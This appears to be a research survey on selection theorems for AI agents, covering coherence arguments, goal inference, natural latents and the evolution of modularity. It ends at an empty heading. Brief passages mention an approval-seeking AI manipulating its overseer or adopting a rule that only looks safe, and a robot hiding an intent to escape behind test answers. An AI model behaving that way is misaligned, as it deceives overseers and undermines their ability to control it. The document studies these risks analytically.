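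Suppose that on a quarter of evenings John and David start with mushroom and someone offers them anchovy. On the other evenings they start with anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. With both vetoes in place, they eat mushroom a quarter of the time and anchovy three-quarters of the time. Now they sign a contract under which John gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability one-third. They gain anchovy on a quarter of evenings and lose it on another quarter, so they eat it as often as before, but they eat pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time. Each of them is better off by 0.25 on average.

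The randomisation matters because if David always gave up his veto, they would eat pepperoni so often that his average would fall from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract of this kind is available whenever the agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. If no three options are related this way, the agent's preferences fit a utility function. They infer that committees will keep signing contracts until they act like a single maximiser, unless the bargaining breaks down.

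They present this as an intuitive argument that still needs a rigorous version, and they list several problems with it. David and John have to agree about how often each offer will come, and they have to look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni came up in sequence on a single evening, a committee that looked ahead while trading could accept the anchovy to get the pepperoni, without any contract. A committee that never looked ahead wouldn't see what it could gain from a contract. A contract also can't resolve some conflicts. If two people are stranded on an island and a boat comes once with room for one of them, no later trade can compensate the other.

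Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the combination of foresight and shortsightedness makes sense if something outside the agent sets its preferences in advance, such as a designer, evolution or gradient descent. This is the case that matters for a selection theorem, but it changes the argument, because natural selection acts through the number of offspring and not through whether David and John are both happier with the pizza. That single number ranks anchovy against mushroom even if the organism has no preference between them. If the difference in offspring is large and the choice comes up often, organisms that choose the fitter option will spread. This is a better reason than any money pump to expect few gaps in an organism's preferences over the choices it often faces. It gives no reason to expect that the organism cares about offspring, or that its preferences are complete in situations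 its ancestors never met.

### Coherence without a purpose

An agent with consistent preferences may still not be trying to achieve anything. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point against using coherence theorems to predict dangerous AI. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that some utility function over histories fits any behaviour, even a rock's, so coherence rules out no behaviour. For example, an academic who keeps handing $20 notes to deans and ends up back where he started has lost nothing by his own preferences if he enjoys handing over the money.

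Gustafsson considers a subtler version of this escape. The academic might prefer being a full professor to being an associate, yet prefer being an associate to being a full professor who paid for what he could have kept for free. If we distinguish outcomes that finely, he can refuse to pay without contradicting himself, but then requiring consistency no longer rules out much.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker conclusion than the one Shah attacks. She takes goal-directed behaviour to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argues that coherence arguments imply a pressure towards it, even if they don't guarantee it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* likewise accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but argues that it misses an important connection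 between coherence and goals.

Training could provide that connection. If a robot is rewarded for reaching a charger, a policy that drives in circles scores badly, and training will change it even though some utility function rates circles highest. The pressure comes from a score that depends on where the robot ends up. If the score depended on each movement separately, as with a robot rewarded for dancing, the same training would produce a coherent policy with no destination. So Shah is right about the theorems, but whether the pressure Grace describes exists in a particular case depends on what the selection process measures.

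### What a goal takes as input

Shah's argument works because a utility function over whole histories is so flexible. The coherence theorems are much narrower and cover only outcomes the agent can bet on. Wentworth was surprised by how little attention economists and AI researchers pay to this difference. They cite the theorems and then use utility functions over complete world states or *trajectories* (sequences of states), most of which no agent could ever bet on.

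Even if the agent is in effect choosing between lotteries over those states, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes the lotteries' probabilities as given. As Wentworth pointed out, we then need another reason to think that those probabilities are a useful model of the environment, and they need not be the agent's own. The problem is worse for variables inside a person's world model, such as a stranger's happiness, because nobody can settle a bet on them directly.

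The input to a utility function may also change from one moment to the next. Xu and Hubinger describe weakness of will this way in *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*. In some internal states, a person chooses actions for their effects on the world, and in others he acts out of habit, as though he valued the action itself. His utility function therefore also takes his internal state as an input.

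Xu and Hubinger also consider agents whose goals concern the decision rule they follow rather than its results. Suppose an AI seeks approval from a human overseer. If it picks whichever action will get the most approval, it has a reason to manipulate the overseer. A *structural* agent would instead adopt the decision rule that the overseer most approves of, and a rule of open manipulation would get little approval. They warn that such an agent might still adopt a rule that only looks safe.

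Another way to write a goal replaces utility with the length of a description. An efficient code gives short names to probable things, using log₂(1/p) bits for something with probability p. Take a utility function u and define a probability for each outcome x by

p(x) = 2^u(x) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The code length of x is then log₂ Z − u(x), so raising expected utility by 1 shortens the expected description by one bit. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0, for example, the probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the code lengths are about 0.8, 1.8 and 2.8 bits. An agent that acts to make the world easy to describe in this code is maximising u.

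Wentworth thinks this equivalence has the right kind of input for human goals and could become part of a selection theorem. It also gives some support to the earlier proposal that a goal is the same type of thing as a world model, since p is a probability distribution over outcomes that describes a world the agent would like. But on its own, the equivalence shows very little about what selection produces, because it holds for any utility function with finite Z, including one that rewards twitching.

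### Why goals are harder to recover than world models

The theorem by Richens and colleagues recovers a world model from behaviour alone, but its test gives the agent every goal. The test can therefore show how the robot models the behaviour of bolts, but not what the robot would do if nobody gave it a goal. A robot with no goals of its own and a robot waiting for a chance to escape could give identical answers to every question in the test. The same limit applies to the results by Nayebi and Cifuentes, which also use agents that take their goals as input.

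Recovering a goal from an agent's own choices has a different obstacle. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), treat a policy as the product of a reward function and a *planner*, which turns rewards into actions. Suppose a diner always picks sausage pizza over cheese pizza. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward |
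|---|---|
| Picks the option with the highest reward | Higher for sausage |
| Picks the option with the lowest reward | Higher for cheese |
| Picks sausage whatever the rewards are | The same for both |

More observations don't help, because pairs like these exist for any policy. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do in such cases, doesn't help either. The second row differs from the first by only two minus signs, so the two are almost equally simple. The third needs no reward function at all and may be simpler than the truth, since a realistic account of human planning would have to include all our biases.

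World models avoid this problem because we can check them against something outside the agent. An engineer who extracts a probability of 0.9 from the robot can turn some bolts and count how often the predicted outcome occurs. A robot's success at goals that other people chose is evidence that it plans well, but nobody can check whether it succeeds at its own goal without already knowing that goal. Inferring the goal therefore requires an assumption about the planner, and money-pump arguments rely on the strong assumption that the agent never acts against its preferences.

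### Asking language models what they prefer

Researchers have also measured how consistent the preferences of trained systems are. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a sum of money or some event in world politics. They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, and then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome x varies randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The chance that the language model chooses x over y is then

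Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

This description fitted more capable models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the academic's. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers about three outcomes are cycles. Mazeika and colleagues took the trend as evidence that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

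The low rate of cycles is evidence that the answers aren't noise, but it is weaker evidence of a goal. A model that scored each description by how pleasant it sounded, and chose the higher score, would also produce no cycles, whether or not the score affected how it carried out tasks. A forced choice between two outcomes also doesn't reveal a preferential gap. A model with no preference between the egg and the album still has to name one, and if it names each half the time, the fitted utilities will treat it as indifferent. Thornley's test would add a dollar to the egg and check whether the answers shift.

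The answers may also be too unstable to count as preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested survey questions used to measure the cultural values of language models and found that the results varied considerably with question format. A utility function fitted to one format may therefore describe only the model's response to that format. Showing that selection had given the model a goal would require the same utilities to predict its choices across formats, and also its actions in tasks where nobody asks what it prefers.

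## Do selected systems describe the world with the same variables?

A type signature that specifies only a world model and a goal leaves open whether anything in the agent's model corresponds to the concepts a person uses. For example, an engineer might want a robot to keep a pump's bearing in good condition. The robot could predict everything the pump does without having a variable for the bearing. It might track a blend of vibration, heat and running hours, and its goal might be a function of that blend. The engineer couldn't read the goal or write a new one until she worked out what in the blend corresponds to her idea of a bearing.

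### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* would give her reason to expect one. An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of the detail, as "water bottle" leaves out the positions of the molecules. In his interview with AXRP, Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three parts:

- many kinds of agents under selection in our world converge on roughly the same abstractions;
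- these are mostly the abstractions that people use;
- they come mostly from information that is relevant at a distance.

Wentworth has theorems for the third part. Physical influence passes only between neighbouring places, and noise destroys most of the information it carries. His "telephone theorem" states that the only information still relevant far away is information that survives each step almost perfectly. The speed of a gear affects machinery at the far end of a shaft, but the jostling of the gear's atoms has no noticeable effect there. An agent that wants to predict or influence the far end can therefore use the gear's speed but has no use for the motion of its atoms. However, Wentworth said that the mathematics did not yet address which agents converge.

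He cites how babies learn words as evidence for the hypothesis. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort million-bit images into apples and everything else, so a baby with no prior preference among them would need about 2^1,000,000 examples. Babies need only one or two, so they must start with strong expectations about what kinds of things have names. But babies and the adults who teach them got these expectations from the same evolutionary history, so babies' success is weak evidence about a mind with a different origin.

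Wentworth also conjectures that agents themselves are abstractions of this kind. He expects that, for some chunks of the world, a summary of the form (A → B) → A captures almost all the information that travels far away. For example, the commuter's colleagues across town can predict when she will arrive from the timetable and the way she responds to it, and knowing the states of her individual neurons would barely improve their prediction.

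If the conjecture is right, it would answer the embedding question for such agents, because the abstract agent would be whatever information about the physical agent survives at a distance. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and a proof would also have to rule out rocks, which fit the type as constant functions.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define which of the latent variables that a model infers should be easy to share. Given two observable things X₁ and X₂, a latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

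- *mediation*: once you know Λ, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂;
- *redundancy*: you can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Suppose someone flips a coin in two runs of 1,000 flips, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The bias meets the first condition exactly. If you know that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the first run doesn't help you predict the second. The bias also comes close to meeting the second condition. You can estimate it from either run with a standard error of about 0.016, which is enough to distinguish a bias of 0.6 from one of 0.7.

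Neither run gives the exact bias, though, so redundancy can hold only for a rounded version of it, and rounding weakens mediation. The two runs share about 3.9 bits of information. Suppose you record only the approximate fraction of heads in the first run.

| What you record | Uncertainty about it after seeing only the second run | Information the two runs still share once you know it |
|---|---|---|
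| Which half of the range from 0 to 1 | 0.06 bits | 2.9 bits |
| Which tenth | 0.44 bits | 1.0 bits |
| Which hundredth | 2.8 bits | under 0.1 bits |

A perfect natural latent would have zero in both columns. Rounding to the nearest tenth gives the lowest total error of the three, about 1.4 bits. As the runs get longer, they share more information, but the error at the best level of rounding stays about the same, so the rounded bias captures a larger fraction of the shared information.

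Some pairs of observations have no exact natural latent. Suppose two gauges each read high or low, and agree three-quarters of the time. Every combination of readings can occur, so any quantity you can work out with certainty from either gauge alone must be a constant. A constant doesn't mediate between the gauges, because they remain correlated once you know it. In general, an exact natural latent exists only if you can work out some quantity with certainty from either observation alone, and the two observations are independent once you know that quantity.

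### When one agent's variable is a function of another's

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, and each has a latent variable that mediates between the observations. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

If Alice's latent is natural, she can work it out from either observation alone, so it is information that the two observations share. Bob's latent must contain all the information they share, because the observations are independent once you know his latent. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's.

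Conversely, Bob could use the whole first observation as his latent, since it contains all the information that the first observation gives about the second. He could also use the whole second observation. Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's in both cases only if each observation on its own determines Alice's latent, which is the redundancy condition.

If Bob's latent for the coin includes everything in Alice's, plus the coin's weight and the year it was minted, he can work out her latent from his own, but she can't work out his. But if both latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

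The theorem tolerates errors in the two conditions. If Bob's latent leaves the observations sharing ε₁ bits, and neither observation alone leaves more than ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then

uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂.

Wentworth and Lorell apply this to a latent that records only whether heads or tails was more common in the first run. The second run leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the latent, so knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

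Agreement on predictions matters more. Suppose Alice expects two independent strings of a million random bits, while Bob expects the strings to be identical except for a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance that they are independent. Alice's natural latent is empty, but Bob's contains the whole string, a difference of a million bits. Yet if Alice is right, Bob needs at most 50 extra bits to encode both strings using his predictions, whereas Alice would need about a million extra bits if Bob is right. Two agents' latents can therefore be far apart even when their predictions are close by one of these measures.

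Even when the function exists, it may be hard to find. Bob could encrypt the bias and store it with the key. Alice's latent would still be a function of his, but an engineer examining his memory might see only noise. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

### A failed proof and its replacement

The exact bias of the coin is a *stochastic* natural latent, because the observations don't determine its value. The redundancy condition for such latents is weaker and requires only that, once you have seen one observation, the other adds little information about the latent. Each run of 1,000 flips adds about half a bit of information about the bias once you have seen the other, so the total error is about 1 bit. The tenths in the table are a *deterministic* latent, with an error of about 1.4 bits.

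The translation theorem concerns deterministic latents. It would apply more widely if every good stochastic latent came with a deterministic one that was nearly as good. In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented a proof of this, using a lemma from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. In the lemma, the latent is replaced with a random draw based on only one of the observations. The draw meets one redundancy condition exactly, and the error in the other was supposed to stay small. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a counterexample in which that error grew more than tenfold.

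The proof failed, as an update to the forum version of *Natural Latents* acknowledges. The translation theorem is unaffected because it doesn't use the lemma. A corrected lemma, which uses a different measure of error, followed in October 2025.

Harwood and Gillen also worked out the errors of two simple deterministic latents. One copies an observation, so it mediates perfectly, and the other is a constant, so it is perfectly redundant. For the gauges that agree 75% of the time, the copy has an error of 0.81 bits and the constant 0.19. If the gauges agreed 99% of the time, the copy would have an error of 0.08 bits and the constant 0.92. In the family of distributions they plotted, the best deterministic latent never seemed to have more than about twice the error of the best stochastic one.

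A proof that appeared in August 2026 covers any two observations with finitely many possible values. Language models helped write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. The proof shows that for any stochastic latent, there is a deterministic one with at most 1,771 times the total error. Later proofs reduced this factor to 96, and numerical experiments suggest that the true value is around 2. If a stochastic latent has an error of 0.01 bits, the deterministic error is at most 17.7 bits under the first proof, 0.96 bits under the improved one, and 0.02 bits if the factor is 2.

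### Two memories that match

Nayebi starts from performance instead of predictions. His memory theorem showed that an agent with low regret must distinguish histories that call for opposite confident bets. He concludes in a corollary that if two agents' regret on the same bets approaches zero, their memories are the same up to relabelling, meaning that each is a function of the other.

The corollary gives every history a *profile*, which lists the right answer to each test as "yes", "no" or "unsure". With a margin of 0.25, "yes" means a probability of at least 0.75 and "no" means at most 0.25. An agent with low regret must store histories with different profiles differently. The proof also assumes *minimality*, which means that the agent stores histories with the same profile identically. Each memory is then a relabelled copy of the profile, so the two memories match up to relabelling.

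Half of the conclusion therefore depends on assuming minimality. Suppose two robots both remember whether a pump made a grinding noise this morning, which is all their bets depend on. One also remembers the day of the week, and the other remembers which of four companies made the pump. Both bet perfectly, but neither memory is a function of the other. Without minimality, the argument shows only that both robots remember whether the pump made the noise. A selection process that penalised storage, as in the Gooder Regulator Theorem, could justify assuming minimality, but Nayebi's corollary doesn't include such a penalty.

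The first half also assumes that whenever two profiles differ, some test calls for opposite confident bets. A profile with "yes" for a test differs from one with "unsure", but "yes" may be the better bet for both. The corollary doesn't apply if the evaluation includes such pairs and no other test separates them.

### Different needs and different senses

Harwood has also argued against the natural abstraction hypothesis itself, because what a system abstracts depends on its needs and senses. For example, a bee and a florist have reasons to describe the same flowers differently. The bee can see ultraviolet markings on petals that are invisible to the florist, who sorts the flowers by stem length, which is of no use to the bee.

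The translation theorem doesn't answer this objection, because it assumes that both agents divide the world into the same observations and make the same predictions about them. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that capable agents aren't limited to their original senses. People can't see ultraviolet light, but scientists have a variable for it because they built instruments that detect it. The bee and the florist might each use part of a common stock of abstractions, and an agent with more varied tasks would use more of it.

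This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. If two narrow systems share few variables, a defender can say they weren't general enough. An engineer who wants to read a robot's variables would also need to know how general the robot has to be before its variables match hers.

### Does selection favour natural latents?

Wentworth and Lorell have proved theorems about when natural latents exist and when other agents' variables determine them. They have not proved that selection favours systems that use natural latents, but they offer two intuitive arguments for it. First, if a system predicts one observation from another and can pass only a little information between them, it should pass the smallest variable that mediates between the two. Second, if a system has to reason reliably when individual inputs may fail, it should track redundant information, meaning what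 it can work out from any of them. A natural latent is both the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable.

How much these arguments show depends on the task. Suppose a gambler watches the first run of coin flips and can then bet, at even odds, on whether heads will be more common in the second. She needs to remember only which side was more common in the first run. A selection process that penalised storage would leave her with just this one bit, which misses 2.9 bits of the information the two runs share. She would need a more precise estimate of the coin's bias only if the odds varied, just as the bettor with the barometer needed a third mark only when ticket prices varied.

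Optimal performance doesn't guarantee that systems use the same variables either. Wentworth said on the AXRP podcast that an optimal system could encrypt its inputs and decrypt its outputs, so that everything in between looks like noise. He expects that requiring optima to be broad and robust would rule out such designs. He also expects theorems showing that evolved agents reason with natural abstractions and that their goals tend to take estimates of these abstractions as inputs. Nobody has proved either result.

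Without such a theorem, the main evidence comes from comparing trained networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared networks trained on images with networks trained on text. They gave one network a set of pictures and the other the captions, and checked whether both represented the same items as similar. Their score is 1 if each item has the same nearest neighbours in both networks, and close to 0 if the networks are unrelated. More capable language models matched the image networks better, but the highest score was only about 0.16.

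Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that modern networks largely converge on common representations. A score of 0.16 shows some convergence between images and text, but "largely" seems too strong. People wrote the captions and the training text, so the networks may partly have learned human abstractions from human language instead of finding them independently. Two networks could also agree on which machines are similar without either having a separate variable for the bearing.

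## Does selection favour systems made of separate modules?

Suppose two robots each value loosening a bolt at 10 and succeed with probability 0.9 on each attempt. The first stores both numbers and multiplies them when choosing an action. The second stores only the product, 9, as a Q-learning agent does in its table of estimated values. If the owner no longer needs loose bolts, an engineer can set the first robot's 10 to zero without changing what it knows about bolts. The second robot doesn't store the 10 separately, so overwriting its 9 also erases what it learned about its chance of success.

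The first robot keeps its goal and its world model in separate modules. A *module* is a part with a narrow interface, meaning that little information passes between it and the rest of the system, even though a lot can happen inside it. A system without modules may be representable as having a goal and a world model without implementing them.

Organisms are highly modular. Biologists can swap out a bacterium's receptor circuit to make it follow a different chemical. Wentworth's *Evolution of Modularity* contrasts organisms with the designs produced by simulated evolution, which are usually not modular. Selection operates in both cases, so something else must explain the difference.

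### Measuring modularity

The usual measure, Q, treats a system as a network of nodes and connections. In its simplest form, one divides the nodes into modules and adds up, over the modules,

(share of all connections that lie inside the module) − (share of all connection ends in the module)².

The second term is the share of connections that would lie inside the module if the same ends were joined at random. Q is the highest total that any division gives. For example, two triangles joined by a single link have seven connections. Each triangle contains three of them and half of the ends, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36. If all six nodes were connected to each other, no division would score above 0.

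*Selection Theorems: Modularity* describes a project that Callum McDougall, Avery and Lucius Bushnaq began in 2022, with Wentworth as mentor, to study how to measure modularity and what selects for it. They were dissatisfied with Q because it counts connections instead of measuring information. Two connections with weights of 2 and −2 can carry the same signal to the same node and cancel out, yet Q counts both. Measuring the information that two parts share is also flawed, because parts that never communicate can share a lot of information just by receiving the same input.

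### Goals that share subproblems

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed an explanation for modularity in 2005. They evolved small neural networks that looked at a grid of pixels, four wide and two high. The left and right halves of the grid each had their own set of patterns that counted as objects. The networks did not become modular when the goal was always to report whether both halves contained an object. When the goal switched every few generations between "both" and "either", the networks evolved one module for each half and a small part that combined the results.

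A modular network can make this switch with one change. Suppose the final node receives a 1 for each half that contains an object and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 1.5 gives "both", and a threshold of 0.5 gives "either". In a non-modular network, the same switch might require many changes at once. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later described a simple model of such changing goals that can be solved mathematically, without simulation.

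The original result may be fragile, though. McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq repeated the neural-network experiment with a simpler rule for choosing parents, and their networks stayed non-modular across a wide range of mutation rates and population sizes. They suspected that switching repeatedly between the same two goals favours networks that are good at that switch, whether or not they are modular. A better test might draw each new goal at random from a large set with the same subproblems and never repeat one. They also acknowledged that their search might have failed to find the modular designs.

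Simulations of gene networks suggest that changing targets don't always produce modules. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, the target pattern of gene activity alternated as hosts and parasites evolved against each other. Modularity didn't increase for any combination of parameters, even when only half of the genes in the pattern affected the contest. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010), did get modules when the targets partly overlapped. They attribute this to specialisation, in which one set of genes has to produce a new pattern while preserving an old one, as when the same genome builds both muscle and liver. Specialisation requires conditions to differ within an organism's life, but it doesn't require the goal to change over generations.

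Whether modules evolve can also depend on the kind of mutation. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares mutations that add a random number to a connection's strength with mutations that multiply the strength by a random number. Doubling a strength of 0.01 only raises it to 0.02, while adding 0.1 raises it to 0.11. Multiplication therefore tends to keep weak connections weak. When particular groups of inputs affect particular groups of outputs, multiplicative mutations produce modules and additive ones don't.

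Modules help only if they match the changes that selection favours. A network with one module for the top row of pixels and another for the bottom row, for example, would have no advantage in combining answers about left and right. Altenberg (2005) argues more generally that the evolutionary benefits credited to modularity come from an alignment between the ways organisms can vary and the directions in which selection pushes them. Modularity can make this alignment easier to achieve but doesn't guarantee it.

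### A cost on connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2012), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, kept the goal fixed and penalised connections. Their networks also had to report whether both halves of an eight-pixel grid contained an object. Each run evolved a population of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations. In one set of 50 runs, selection depended only on how many of the 256 possible patterns a network classified correctly. In the other set, selection also favoured a low total squared length of connections, but only a quarter of the time, so that performance mattered more.

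Clune and colleagues also compared how well the two kinds of network adapt. They took networks that performed perfectly from each treatment, changed the goal, and counted the generations until performance was perfect again. The table gives medians, except for the percentage of runs.

| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Q after 25,000 generations | 0.18 | 0.42 |
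| Runs that put left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Patterns classified correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

A separate search for good networks explains the difference in Q. It found perfect networks at many levels of connection cost and modularity, so selection for performance alone would not favour modules. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were modular. Selecting for low connection cost also moved populations away from non-modular designs that were good but not perfect, which may be why it improved performance.

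Clune and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Replacing the connection cost with a random number didn't produce the same effect, and neither did making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one. Penalising the number of connections instead of their length worked about as well. Another research group got modules from a connection cost when optimising the layout of computer chips. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* that a connection cost also led networks to arrange their modules hierarchically. Without the cost, the networks didn't become hierarchical even when the task was.

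In their own runs with switching goals, Clune and colleagues found that fast switching produced about as much modularity as a connection cost did. So the effect exists in at least one setup similar to the one where McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq failed to find it. Slower switching produced less modularity than the connection cost did. A connection cost also seems easier to find in nature, since nobody knows how many environments change in the right way and often enough.

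But a connection cost doesn't always produce modules that match the subproblems. In 44% of the runs, the left and right inputs were not in separate modules. The cost also raised Q when the task was to detect whether any four pixels were black, which requires information from the whole grid. A network can therefore have a higher Q just because its wiring is sparse, even if none of its modules corresponds to a subproblem.

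These networks had at most 23 nodes, and it is unclear how well the results apply to modern AI systems. Long connections in a brain use more material and energy and delay signals, but connecting distant units in a simulated network usually takes no extra resources. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, but this can favour extra connections. If two units carry the same signal, a single weight of 2 adds 4 to the penalty, while two weights of 1 have the same effect and add only 2. McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq noted that modern image networks nevertheless appear somewhat modular by default. Pressure to limit connections is therefore probably not the only cause of modularity.

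### Are modular optima broad?

Wentworth's simplest argument for expecting modular systems to have broad optima is based on counting the parameter changes whose effects stay inside a module. If a module has many more parameters than its interface has dimensions, there should be many ways to change those parameters without changing the signals the module sends to the rest of the system.

The count has to cover every input, because the module must send the right signal each time. Suppose a module with 40 adjustable weights summarises the left half of the grid in a single number. The left half has four pixels and can show 16 patterns, so keeping the summary correct imposes at most 16 conditions on small changes to the weights. To a first approximation, the weights can then change in at least 24 independent directions without affecting anything outside the module. Two such modules have at least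 48 free directions. A tangled network with 80 weights has to keep its output correct on all 256 patterns, which could impose more conditions than the network has weights.

This gives the claim some support, but it provides only a minimum for the modular network and no minimum for the tangled one. If many of the tangled network's 256 conditions repeat each other, it might have just as much freedom as the modular one.

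Wentworth's other argument uses curvature. Near an optimum, changing two parameters by x and y raises the loss by about

½(ax² + 2bxy + cy²).

Here a and c are the second derivatives for each parameter, and b measures how much the two interact. The determinant, ac − b², is largest when b = 0. Wentworth took this to mean that optima are broadest when parameters in different modules don't interact.

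However, a larger determinant means a smaller region of low loss. The changes that raise the loss by at most ½ form an ellipse with area π/√(ac − b²). If a = c = 4, the determinant is 16 without interaction and 7 with b = 3, which gives areas of about 0.79 and 1.19. The interaction makes the region larger because one parameter can compensate for the other. Increasing x by 0.5 and decreasing y by 0.5 raises the loss by 1 without the interaction but by only 0.25 with it. When a reader questioned the argument, Wentworth replied that he had plausibly made a sign error, and that the second derivatives might have been the wrong things to keep fixed.

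The argument works if we fix the range of each parameter instead. With b = 3, each parameter can move up to 0.76 from its best value if the other compensates, compared with 0.5 when b = 0. If we increase all the curvatures in proportion until the range is 0.5 again, the area falls to 0.52. In general, of all the ellipses that exactly fit a given box, the one without interaction has the largest area. But neither natural selection nor gradient descent fixes the size of the box, so this normalisation needs its own justification.

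Other ways to measure breadth give different answers again.

| Measure | No interaction | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the region, with a = c = 4 | 0.79 | 1.19 |
| Area of the region, with ranges fixed at 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Average loss from independent random changes of typical size 0.1, with a = c = 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Loss from a change of length 0.1 in the worst direction, with a = c = 4 | 0.02 | 0.035 |

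The third row is probably the most relevant to mutations that affect each parameter independently. In that row, the interaction makes no difference because it increases the harm from some combinations of changes and reduces the harm from others by the same amount.

Later work on flat optima suggests that redundancy matters more than modularity. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* connects flatness to parameters whose effects on behaviour overlap. *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features* (McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq, 2022) likewise relates breadth to the number and size of a network's independent features. If a network's output is (a + b)x, raising a and lowering b by the same amount has no effect, so the optimum is perfectly flat in that direction. If the output is ax₁ + bx₂ and the two inputs are unrelated, the parameters act separately, but any change to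 them affects the output. The more modular network therefore has the narrower optimum. The two networks do different jobs, so this doesn't refute Wentworth's claim. Proving the claim would require showing that modular designs have more redundancy than tangled ones that do the same job.

### Modules that evolution can reuse

Charlie Steiner, commenting on Wentworth's post, thought that the argument from breadth might have biology backwards. A mutation in the genes that lay out an animal's body can add an entire segment, which is a large change that isn't automatically harmful rather than a small change that has no effect. Steiner suggested that evolution favours modules with simple interfaces because copies of them have a good chance of working elsewhere.

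On this account, modules are useful because they let a small genetic change adapt an organism to a new environment. The adaptation times in the experiment by Clune and colleagues fit this well. But an advantage in future environments can't explain how the first modules arose, because selection can't favour faster adaptation until there is enough modularity to speed it up. Clune and colleagues suggest that connection costs could produce the first modules, and selection for adaptability could then increase modularity.

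### Separate tests don't require separate parts

Nayebi derives a form of modularity from performance alone, without assuming costs or changing goals. His corollary on *block-structured* tests assumes that the tests fall into non-overlapping groups, such as questions about filters and questions about bearings. An agent with low average regret must then remember the distinctions that each group requires.

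The corollary applies his memory theorem to one group at a time. With a margin of 0.25, the chance of drawing a pair of histories that the memory merges, and a test in the group on which they need opposite confident bets, is at most

3 × average regret / share of all tests that belong to the group.

Suppose 90% of the tests concern filters, 10% concern bearings, and average regret is 0.02. The chance is then at most about 7% for filters but 60% for bearings, because an agent can neglect a rare group without raising its average regret much.

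Nayebi calls this "informational modularity". It describes what the memory has to distinguish, and does not require a separate part for each group of tests. Suppose a robot must remember whether a pump made a grinding noise this morning, to answer questions about bearings, and whether the factory is using river water, to answer questions about filters. It could store each fact in its own cell or both facts in a single voltage.

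| This morning's sound | Water | Two cells | One voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grinding | River | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Smooth | River | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Smooth | Mains | 0, 0 | 2 |
| Grinding | Mains | 1, 0 | 3 |

Both memories distinguish all four cases, so both robots can bet perfectly on every test and satisfy the corollary equally well. But an engineer can correct the first robot's record from river water to mains water by clearing the second cell. In the second robot, she has to raise the voltage by 1 if the pump ran smoothly and by 3 if it made a grinding noise, so she can't correct the record of the water without first checking what the robot recorded about the sound.

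## Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like internal structure?

The robot with two memory cells and the robot with a single voltage place the same bets, so nobody can tell them apart that way. Similarly, an agent's behaviour as a whole may not reveal its internal structure. In 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. The research group Dovetail, in *Agent structure problem*, calls a positive answer a "pre-formal conjecture", because nobody has defined its terms precisely enough to prove or refute it.

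Garrabrant suggested that an architecture might count as agent-like if it has a world model and a goal, and searches over its possible outputs for one that leads to the goal according to the model. He also pointed out that the claim that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture becomes trivially true if we define agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce.

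### What Wentworth asked for

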